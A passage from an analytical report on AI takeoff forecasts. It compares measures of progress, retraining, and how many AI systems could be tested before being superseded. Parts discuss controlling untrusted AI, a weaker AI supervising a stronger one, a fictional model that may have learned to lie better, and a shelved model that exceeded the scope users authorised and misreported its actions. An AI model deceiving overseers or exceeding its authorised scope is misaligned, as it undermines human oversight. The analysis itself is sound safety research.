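| 10% less time than the last | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| The same time | 4.1 years | 8.2 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 5.5 years | 16.3 years |

A 10% change would be hard to tell from noise because there are few past doublings. Uncertainty about the required horizon makes this worse, because the rows differ more as the target gets longer.

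AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group subtracts 1 and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. In mid-2026 uplift was about 2, and Kokotajlo's median estimate of uplift at an AC was 20. The remainder would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings (own arithmetic). This is a much shorter extrapolation than extending time horizons from hours to years, but it depends on measuring uplift accurately. Kwa's February model also avoids time horizons and uses software efficiency instead.

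Time horizons and capability indices also give different estimates of past acceleration. Epoch AI finds that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizon data show a 40% acceleration in October of that year. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI tests results like these by repeating the analysis with different sets of models, such as only those that set a record at release, or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

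Both measures also become less reliable as models improve. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted in its assessment that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. When models succeed at almost every task, a few difficult tasks determine the result, and small differences between models become hard to detect. Adding longer tasks is expensive because a person may have to spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes. In a takeoff, testers would have to build these harder tests while models improved faster than they do now.

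### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can track progress without ever harder tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers track this measure. Pachocki argues that most of a modern AI's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data.

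Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a passage, the tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so tokens given a lower probability count for more. The average is called log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or loss, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.90 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and 0.69 corresponds to two (own arithmetic, using natural logarithms).

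OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Until early 2026 log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

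*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning that models write out. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a suggested yardstick.

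Such limits could soon apply. GPT-4.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.876. Reaching 0.70 from there would take eight years at the old rate and a little over thirteen months at the new one (own arithmetic).

One limit is hard to apply to every company, mainly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 30% more tokens. If the model using fewer tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, the other's would be 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window (own arithmetic). Developers can correct for this by dividing by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens, but they would have to agree to do so.

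Perplexity also misses a large part of recent progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The two models are 26 points apart on Epoch AI's index, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate (own arithmetic). Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

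The sharp fall since then might be partly due to how OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. If the fall is real, it bears on the dispute about Anthropic. Loss doesn't include gains from reinforcement learning, so something other than a late start on reasoning models would have sped up OpenAI's progress in 2026, though that could be larger training runs as easily as help from AI.

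### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

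The first is that loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures that Kaplan uses to show this:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
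| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit just below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while the index rose by 22 points.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change the number without changing what a model can do, by adjusting how they train it or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable but would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to some of the tokens.

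The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. In a sample of 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. A limit would therefore leave progress at about half its normal pace, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

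These figures may not apply to the leading companies. If a limit closed off pretraining, those companies would put more effort into the other methods, and progress might slow by less than half. Even so, a measure that misses half of progress could be useful alongside one that captures the rest.

Kaplan proposes using several measures together, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so for now they can compare only how steeply their loss curves fall, not the losses themselves.

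## Model generations and systems that can be evaluated

Index points and perplexity show how fast AI is improving, but not how many separate systems a developer builds along the way. People who discuss alignment often count generations instead, as Christiano does when he expects better grading in training to help for the next few. A "generation" can be any of these:

- a model with a new name or version number
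- a model that the developer has trained from scratch
- a fixed jump in effective compute, such as 100-fold
- a model that takes over research work inside the company from the one before it

For the same company in the same year, these counts can differ several-fold.

### Names and models in 2026

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names, Fable and Mythos. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes both as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic had described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one model, and also released version 5.1 in two forms.

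Between February and November 2026, Anthropic had models called Opus 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Mythos Preview; and versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. By this report's count, which leaves out Anthropic's smaller models, these eleven names refer to at most eight underlying models.

Version names are also a poor guide to how much a model has improved. In April, Anthropic reported "a striking leap" on many benchmarks from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Opus 5 came out in July with a new whole version number, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale.

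Training runs are even harder to count from outside, because a new version number may mean a new run or just more training of the same model. In early 2025, Davidson put the gap between leading models at one to two years. Mythos Preview and its three successors, up to version 5.2 in November, came out about ten weeks apart on average (own arithmetic). Faster progress may explain part of the difference, but a new version number probably also marks a smaller step than it used to.

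A list of releases also leaves out models that never reach the public. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. OpenAI had built and tested the model, so it belongs in a count of systems that people could learn from.

Counting fixed jumps in effective compute avoids relying on model names. Forethought notes that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, and three more to reach OpenAI's o3. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, each of those jumps was about 1,000-fold, so six orders of magnitude would contain only two of them (own arithmetic). But nobody can measure effective compute precisely, especially across a change of methods.

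For takeoff, the most important number is how many models are in use inside the company, because these models speed up the research and a dangerous one could do harm there before anyone outside knew about it.

### The numbered agents in *AI 2027*

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of models numbered Agent-0 to Agent-5, but the story describes development that is closer to continuous. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost without a break and updates it every day. Agent-3 follows in March 2027, after two algorithmic breakthroughs. It first makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress four times as fast, and a few months later, still under the same name, ten times as fast. Agent-4, which arrives in September, starts as a copy of Agent-3 and is then trained much more intensively.

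Counting model names, training runs from scratch, or daily updates doesn't give a sensible number of systems to test. Agent-2 through Agent-4 are three names, but Agent-4 doesn't come from a new training run from scratch, and counting every daily update would give hundreds of systems. Most daily updates would change very little, while Agent-3 changes so much under one name that a test from March could be out of date by the summer.

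The public sees even less of the series. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 internally for about four months before it releases a smaller version, Agent-3-mini. Outside evaluators get one week with Agent-3-mini before its release. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the institute doesn't see the models doing the research. The scenario is fictional, but a real agreement with the same wording would have the same gap.

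### Retraining

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Davidson put the length of a leading training run at about three months. At that length, a company that trains every model from scratch could complete only about four runs in a row each year, however quickly its AIs found better algorithms.

The company can avoid this by using some of its progress to shorten its training runs. When its methods become twice as efficient, it can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time, provided it can spread the work over enough chips. Cutting a run from 100 days to 12.5 uses up an eightfold gain in efficiency, or 0.9 OOMs, without making the AI any more capable (own arithmetic).

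Davidson estimated that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. If training runs also have to take half as long, software has to double a sixth time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger in extreme scenarios. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

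That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also tried a simple simulation in which the runs are still long when AI takes over the research. Half the compute then goes to finding better algorithms and half to training. The simulation has no limit on how good software can get, so progress eventually becomes infinitely fast. The table shows how many months that takes.

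| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Training runs start at 30 days | Training runs start at 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In this version, retraining makes the takeoff two to three and a half times as long. The more suddenly AI automates research, the more realistic this version is, because companies would have had no reason to shorten their training runs beforehand. Neither calculation includes improvements that don't require retraining from scratch, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a model. Davidson thinks these could still allow a very fast takeoff.

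Davidson and Houlden used the gradual version in their later forecast, and it barely changed the results. Forethought gives a 57% chance of three years' progress within a year with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years' progress, the chances are 19% and 17%. Retraining appears to make fast progress slightly more likely, but the paper's main results, also calculated without retraining, are 57% and 18%, so differences of a point or two may be noise in the simulations.

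The effect is small partly because the forecast already allows for training time in its estimate that ASARA makes software progress 8 times as fast, so the adjustment affects only how the pace changes afterwards. At the median values, *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, software has to double 20 times before the pace doubles, and the adjustment adds only one more doubling. The adjustment also reduces any slowdown, because the company can let its training runs get longer again and put the efficiency gains into better models. If *r* is 0.6, each doubling takes 12% longer than the last instead of 15% (own arithmetic).

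The adjustment is probably too small, though. Davidson and Houlden's model counts a twofold gain in training efficiency as two doublings of software, so halving the training time should require two doublings instead of one. At the median values this would raise the requirement from 20 doublings to 22, still a minor change (own arithmetic). It would matter more at the fast end of their range. With *r* at 3.6 and *p* at 0.6, software has to double only 2.3 times before the pace doubles, and two extra doublings would raise that to 4.3.

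Shorter training runs matter more for testing than for the speed of takeoff. If a company shortened its runs to match an eightfold increase in pace, a 100-day run would take 12.5 days, and a new model could be ready about every two weeks (own arithmetic). In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says the need for shorter runs would push companies towards smaller and faster models, at least as an intermediate step.

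### Two limits on the number of evaluable systems

An evaluable system has to be different enough to need testing and last long enough for people to test it. Each condition limits how many there can be:

- the total distance AI advances, divided by the size of step that calls for a new test
- the time available, divided by the time one test takes

The number of systems that can be evaluated is at most the lower of these two results. For an advance of six OOMs, the distance allows the following numbers of systems (own arithmetic, rounded to whole numbers).

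| A new test after each | Step in OOMs | Systems in six OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold increase | 2.00 | 3 |
| 6-fold increase | 0.78 | 8 |
| 4-fold increase | 0.60 | 10 |
| 2-fold increase | 0.30 | 20 |

The number of systems that can be tested in a year depends on how long each test takes. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so one team could complete four such assessments a year, one after another. If effective compute grew by six OOMs in a year at an even pace, a rule requiring one test per fourfold increase would call for ten tests, but the team would have time for only four. To have every system tested this thoroughly, the developer would have to keep each one in use for eleven weeks before replacing it. Each new system would then have about 18 times the effective compute of the last (own arithmetic).

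Whether a system needs its own test depends on what the test is for. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and expected similar results for Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. That is reasonable, so the pair counts as one system in alignment tests, but they count as two in misuse tests because Fable 5's safeguards block requests that Mythos 5 may answer.

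A change in speed can also matter. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. This would leave less time to stop the model partway through a harmful task, even though it wouldn't change the model's score on a knowledge test.

### What triggers a new test

The 2-, 4- and 6-fold steps in the table come from the first safety policies of three leading developers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

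A testing trigger based on effective compute depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast training efficiency is improving. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and training efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fourfold in a little over six months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, the same growth takes a little over four months (own arithmetic). Two companies with the same policy could test at different intervals because their staff disagreed about efficiency growth.

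A three-month timer is easier to apply, but it doesn't adjust for how fast AI is improving. If the effective compute of the newest system grew by six OOMs in a year at an even pace, it would grow about 32-fold between tests (own arithmetic).

Anthropic has since moved towards assessing several models together. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that Anthropic argued its conclusions would also hold for future models within a stated scope. A February 2026 report covered only Opus 4.6. The August 2026 report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July.

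Anthropic still publishes a separate system card, a document of test results, when it releases a major model. Part of the safety case for Opus 5 was a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Such a comparison saves work when the two models are similar, but it would help less in a takeoff, because the newest system would soon be far more capable than any the company had assessed.

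The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers choose their own trigger points, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development. The code also asks companies for an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This minimum suits the pace of 2025, but in a one-year takeoff it would guarantee only about two reports.

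### How long a test takes

METR was studying how much AI had sped up a whole company, and Bot Mutiny dates METR's work from 12 August to 29 October. Eleven weeks is long for a test of one model. With the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, it is about 27 weeks of one person's work (own arithmetic).

Outside reviews of a company's own tests have varied in how long they take. METR (2026) published its review of the Opus 4.6 risk report on 12 March, about four weeks after the first version of the report. The August report covered models from 15 July, but METR did not publish its review of the section on automated research until 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and had replaced some of the July models. It released Fable 5.2 four days later.

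Adding a second team that starts five and a half weeks after the first could raise the number of eleven-week assessments completed in a year from four to eight, but each result would still take eleven weeks. To test a system before its successor is in use, people have to shorten the test or delay the successor.

AI may make tests shorter. Anthropic already uses an automated assessment to look for misaligned behaviour, and AI that can do most AI research should also be able to do much of the testing. If testing sped up as much as research, the number of systems there is time to evaluate would rise along with the pace of progress.

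However, testing has also become harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. People also have to decide whether to trust an AI's test results. In *AI 2027*, humans need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to help, which keeps the workload manageable but means that a weaker AI is supervising a stronger one.

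### A takeoff that speeds up

Averages over a whole takeoff can hide how little time there is at the end. Suppose the first of six OOMs takes four months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The six then take 4.0, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7 months, or just under twelve in total. The first eleven weeks cover about 0.6 OOMs, and the last eleven cover more than 2.5. These figures are this report's own calculations and assume an even pace within each OOM.

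If the company brings in a new system after every fourfold increase, it uses ten systems before it reaches six OOMs. The first system in the table is the AI that starts the takeoff.

| System | Weeks until its successor is in use |
|---|---|
| 1st | 10.5 |
| 2nd | 9.4 |
| 3rd | 7.3 |
| 4th | 5.8 |
| 5th | 5.1 |
| 6th | 3.6 |
| 7th | 3.2 |
| 8th | 2.5 |
| 9th | 2.0 |
| 10th | 1.7 |

At an even pace, each system would last about five weeks, and people could finish a four-week test on all ten. In the accelerating case, they could finish it only on the first five, which cover the first three OOMs. The later systems, which are the most capable and probably the most dangerous, would be out of date before the results came in. If the test took eleven weeks, people couldn't finish it in time for any of the ten.

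Testers might carry on anyway and start each eleven-week test on the newest system available. This table shows how far behind they would fall.

| Test | OOMs gained by the system under test | OOMs gained by the newest system when the test ends | Difference in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.6 | 4-fold |
| 2nd | 0.6 | 1.4 | 6-fold |
| 3rd | 1.4 | 2.4 | 11-fold |
| 4th | 2.4 | 4.0 | 39-fold |

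A fifth test would end after the company had reached six OOMs. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per OOM, the newest system at the end of the fourth test would be almost 2 SDs more skilled than the one people had just finished testing. The four completed tests give no direct information about any system from the last three and a half OOMs, even though the number of tests is the same as in a steady takeoff.

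The developer could avoid much of this by waiting. If it kept every system in use for at least four weeks, people could test all ten, and the takeoff would take about seven weeks longer. A minimum of eleven weeks would stretch the takeoff from about twelve months to 25. A seven-week delay seems worthwhile for twice as many tested systems, although a company with a close competitor may disagree. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a finished model because of test results.

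### Whether more systems mean more tries

Testing many systems helps only if the lessons still apply to the first AI that could take over. Yudkowsky warns in his essay on irretrievability that if they don't, humanity still has only one try at that AI, even after ten successful tests.

In Clymer's plan, each AI helps to align a slightly more capable successor, so the lessons from one system have to carry over only to the next. The plan depends on small steps and enough time at each one, and a count of systems that can be evaluated is meant to measure both.

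A calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose the first dangerous AI will have a disastrous fault unless people find and fix it beforehand, and each system they can evaluate gives them a 20% chance of doing so. The last column also assumes a 50% chance that the fault is absent or undetectable in every weaker system. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Evaluable systems | Chance of fixing the fault if weaker systems show it | Chance if there is a 50% risk that they don't |
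|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 24% |
| 10 | 89% | 45% |
| 20 | 99% | 49% |

If weaker systems show the fault, going from three systems to ten makes a very large difference. If they might not show it, extra systems still help, but the chance of success can never exceed 50%. Yudkowsky mainly argues that this limit is low. Clymer's argument implies that it is fairly high, at least when the steps are small, and counting systems cannot settle the disagreement.

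The calculation also overestimates how likely testing is to find the fault, because it treats each system as an independent chance to find it. Successive systems share much of their training. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, so it could inherit a fault that earlier tests had missed, and the same tests would probably miss it again. Testing ten closely related systems may therefore be no more likely to reveal the fault than testing two or three independent ones, unless people also improve their tests.

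Good results can also be hard to interpret. During Agent-3's honesty training, OpenBrain's researchers catch it making things up less and less often. It may have become more honest or better at lying, and the researchers can't tell which from their tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, but a way to examine the model's internal reasoning might.

GPT-6.1 Astra provides some evidence for both sides. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope that users had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken. The predecessor's better results therefore didn't carry over to the next version. But OpenAI found the problem because it tested the new model separately before release. Yudkowsky's objection still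 stands, because nobody had reason to think that this model could take over or hide the fault from its testers.

People may also be able to learn from a dangerous system if they can contain it. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt thinks developers might "just barely" control untrusted AI systems 4 SDs above the human range if they strictly limited the number and speed of the copies and had people audit much of the work. His median forecast for the first year ends at about 6 SDs, with millions of fast copies, and he thinks fairly ordinary methods probably couldn't control such systems. He gives a company perhaps a 10–20% chance of avoiding extremely serious security failures if it has good security against human attackers but makes little effort to control its AI and goes as fast as possible.

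At 1.2 SDs per OOM, Greenblatt's AI would reach 4 SDs above the human range after about four OOMs. In the accelerating example, that happens about ten months in. The company then gains the last two OOMs in seven weeks and uses at least three more systems in that time, each for less than three weeks (own arithmetic).

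## The main forecasts translated into common terms

To count the systems people could test during a takeoff, we need to know how much progress the takeoff covers and how long it lasts. The forecasts that end at superintelligence give only the duration, so the amount of progress has to come from another source. The forecasters have already made some of the comparisons between forecasts.

### The forecasters' own comparisons

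Forethought gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the median in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's newer model, which replaced the *AI 2027* forecast, gives a 38% chance of one at least as fast. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

Davidson and Houlden's 20% is the chance of fitting about ten years of progress into thirteen months, starting from ASARA and with no growth in compute. Ten years is their own rough estimate of the progress needed to reach superintelligence. The 38% is the chance of getting from a superhuman coder (SC) to superintelligence (ASI) in the time *AI 2027* allows. It assumes that compute grows, and it involves no conversion into years of progress. Changing a single modelling choice can shift a forecast by almost as much as the gap between these two. When Davidson and Houlden let AI speed up research gradually instead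 of all at once, their chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 18% to 32%.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates one leading company from the present until AI nears the limits of intelligence. Compute and research labour produce better software. Software and compute together determine AI's abilities, which feed back into the research. METR counts 33 parameters in the model, compared with 8 in its own simpler model, and warns that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and more prone to overfitting.

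AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages:

1. AI automates coding, which ends with the automated coder (AC).
2. AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. This goes faster if AI already has good taste when the AC arrives, if its taste improves quickly, and if a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't cancel out the benefit of fast coding.
3. AI does all the research and improves itself. Better coding matters less and less at this stage, because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

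The outcome of the third stage depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than research gets harder. The group summarises this as a ratio, dividing the time AI's contribution to research speed takes to double by the time the previous doubling took. The ratio was about 0.7 in the *AI 2027* forecast and is 1.2 in the new model's median case if only taste improves. At a ratio of 1.2, five doublings would take 7.4 times as long as the first, compared with 2.8 times at 0.7 (own arithmetic).

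The ratio is below 1 in 38% of simulations, but only 17% have a ratio as low as the one in *AI 2027*. The chance of a takeoff as fast as the *AI 2027* median is coincidentally also 38%. It is higher than 17% because the new model also includes growing compute and better coding, which speed up progress at any given ratio.

The biggest change from the old forecast is in how quickly taste improves. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland mostly guessed how long people would need for each step. The new model uses AI's record of moving through the human range, which gives a slower result. That record is a better basis than the guesses, although the third stage takes place above the human range.

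### The latest probabilities

In December 2025 the model, with Lifland's settings, gave a 26% chance of getting from an AC to ASI within a year and a 43% chance within three years. His own forecast was higher, at 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure more because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds hardware or automates the wider economy, which might matter within a year but has much more time to matter within three. He also expects companies with plenty of AI labour to switch to research that needs less compute.

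Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment, but he trusted the model's takeoff forecast less than its date for the AC. He expected little new evidence about takeoff during 2026 and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the exact parameter values.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) shows the size of these adjustments. Lifland's median date for an AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) was a year and a half earlier. His two medians were therefore about three years closer together than the model's (own arithmetic).

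The group's April 2026 update moved the AC medians to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. It also made both forecasters' TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. Subtracting that from their January dates puts TED-AI in about mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland, one year and three years after their AC medians (own arithmetic). TED-AI is still much less capable than ASI.

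The August update left the timelines almost unchanged but altered the takeoff part of the model. AI Futures Project now simulates the training runs that a company needs before it can use better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which makes them more likely. The 30% and 60% estimates predate both changes, so they are approximate.

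Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, adjusted the results in both directions. To allow for automated hardware production, he capped the time from AC to TED-AI in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances of each. To allow for unknown delays, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. These numbers are judgement calls, and they affect the very fast and very slow takeoffs, on which forecasters disagree most.

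### Medians, scenarios and conditions

The median length of a whole takeoff is usually longer than the sum of the medians for its steps. Suppose a takeoff has three independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking a year. The median for each step is one month, so the medians add up to three months. But there is only a 22% chance that all three steps take one month, and the median for the whole takeoff is fourteen months (own arithmetic).

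Subtracting median dates can mislead in the same way. In the *AI 2027* forecast, the median dates for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and for superintelligence are five months apart, but the median simulated time between them is 1.9 months.

The chance of a slow step also helps to explain why the *AI 2027* story is faster than the forecast behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland list both sets of dates:

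| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |

The story's takeoff lasts nine months, about the sum of the three steps' median durations. A story in which no step takes unusually long will nearly always be faster than the median takeoff, because in most possible futures at least one step does. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

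The year 2027 was also the authors' *modal* (single most likely) year, which can be well before the median. AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, had reported a large delay by comparing this old mode with a different kind of figure from the new model. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, by which the group means TED-AI, was 2028 when the scenario came out and the end of 2030 in January 2026, a smaller delay than readers would infer by starting from 2027.

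The figure in those articles came from running the model with every input at its median, which doesn't necessarily give the median of all the simulations. In Forethought's forecast, for example, setting every input to its median gives about 4.4 years of progress in the first year after ASARA. But Forethought's published probabilities, 57% for at least three years of progress and 18% for at least ten, imply a median of about 3.6 years (this report's calculation, assuming that the logarithm of progress follows a bell curve).

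Including compute growth in a forecast affects slow takeoffs more than fast ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence extends past 2100 partly because they hold training compute fixed, so if software progress stalls in their simulation, nothing else can restart it. In the AI Futures Model, more chips eventually restart progress, which makes very slow takeoffs less likely. AI Futures Project thinks even this model underestimates the chance of a takeoff in under ten years, because it leaves out AI's effect on chip production.

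Short timelines and fast takeoffs also tend to go together. Among simulations in which the SC arrives in 2027, 35% have a ratio lower than *AI 2027*'s, compared with 17% of all simulations. One reason, Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research post, is that if AI fully automates research soon, progress must have been fast just beforehand, and extending that pace gives a faster takeoff.

Kokotajlo isn't sure about the correlation. If AI takes longer to automate research, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, and the first methods to succeed may be very wasteful. Both would leave a lot of room for rapid improvement. He may be right about a delay of a decade or more, but Greenblatt's argument seems stronger for the next few years, when companies will have had less time to build up surplus chips.

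Later AC dates tend to come with slower takeoffs in the model, so it is risky to combine one forecaster's date with another's takeoff forecast. *AI 2027*'s median of thirteen months assumes an SC in March 2027, while Lifland's probabilities of 30% and 60% cover all possible AC dates, including late ones. Part of the difference between these forecasts therefore comes from the dates they cover.

Some forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In an August 2026 update, AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This had been unclear, and some of the authors had been making different assumptions. In the same update, AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By this report's own arithmetic, a takeoff at 75% of the scenario's pace would last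 twelve months instead of nine, but the pace before a takeoff is weak evidence about the pace during one.

### The forecasts side by side

The table puts five forecasts into the same units. P means published, C means converted from published figures, and A means assumed for this comparison. The last two rows assume that developers need a new test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and that each test takes eleven weeks, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did.

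| | *AI 2027* | AI Futures Model (Lifland) | Forethought | Redwood Research | Sceptical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | SC (P) | AC (P) | ASARA (P) | Full automation in one company (P) | Full automation (A) |
| End | ASI, every cognitive task (P) | ASI, virtually all cognitive tasks (P) | None; one year (P) | None; one year (P) | ASI (A) |
| Held fixed | Training compute (P) | Nothing; compute grows (P) | Compute (P) | Counts software gains only (P) | Compute, for the first OOM only (A) |
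| Published result | Median of about 1 year (P) | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 (P) | 57% chance of at least 3 years' progress (P) | Median of about 6 OOMs (P) | At most about 1 OOM from software alone (P) |
| Distance | 10 OOMs (C, of which 4 A) | 11.3 OOMs (C) | 3.6 OOMs (C) | 6 OOMs (P) | 9.2 OOMs (C) |
| Calendar time | 13 months (P) | About 2 years (C) | 1 year (P) | 1 year (P) | About 9 years (A) |
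| Systems the distance allows | 17 (C) | 19 (C) | 6 (C) | 10 (C) | 15 (C) |
| Tests the time allows | 5 (C) | 9 (C) | 4 (C) | 4 (C) | 42 (A) |

The lower of the last two figures in each column is the maximum number of systems that people could evaluate. Time limits this number to between four and nine in the first four columns. In the sceptical case, the limit is distance, and people could evaluate all fifteen systems with months to spare.

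Forecasts that look far apart as published are closer when measured by the number of tests a team could finish. Greenblatt expects much more progress in the first year than Davidson and Houlden do, but under either forecast a team running eleven-week tests one after another could finish only four that year. Under Greenblatt's forecast, each system tested would differ more from the previous one.

### Working out the *AI 2027* column

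The forecast directly gives a time of thirteen months, from March 2027 to April 2028. That is about 56 weeks, long enough for five complete eleven-week tests.

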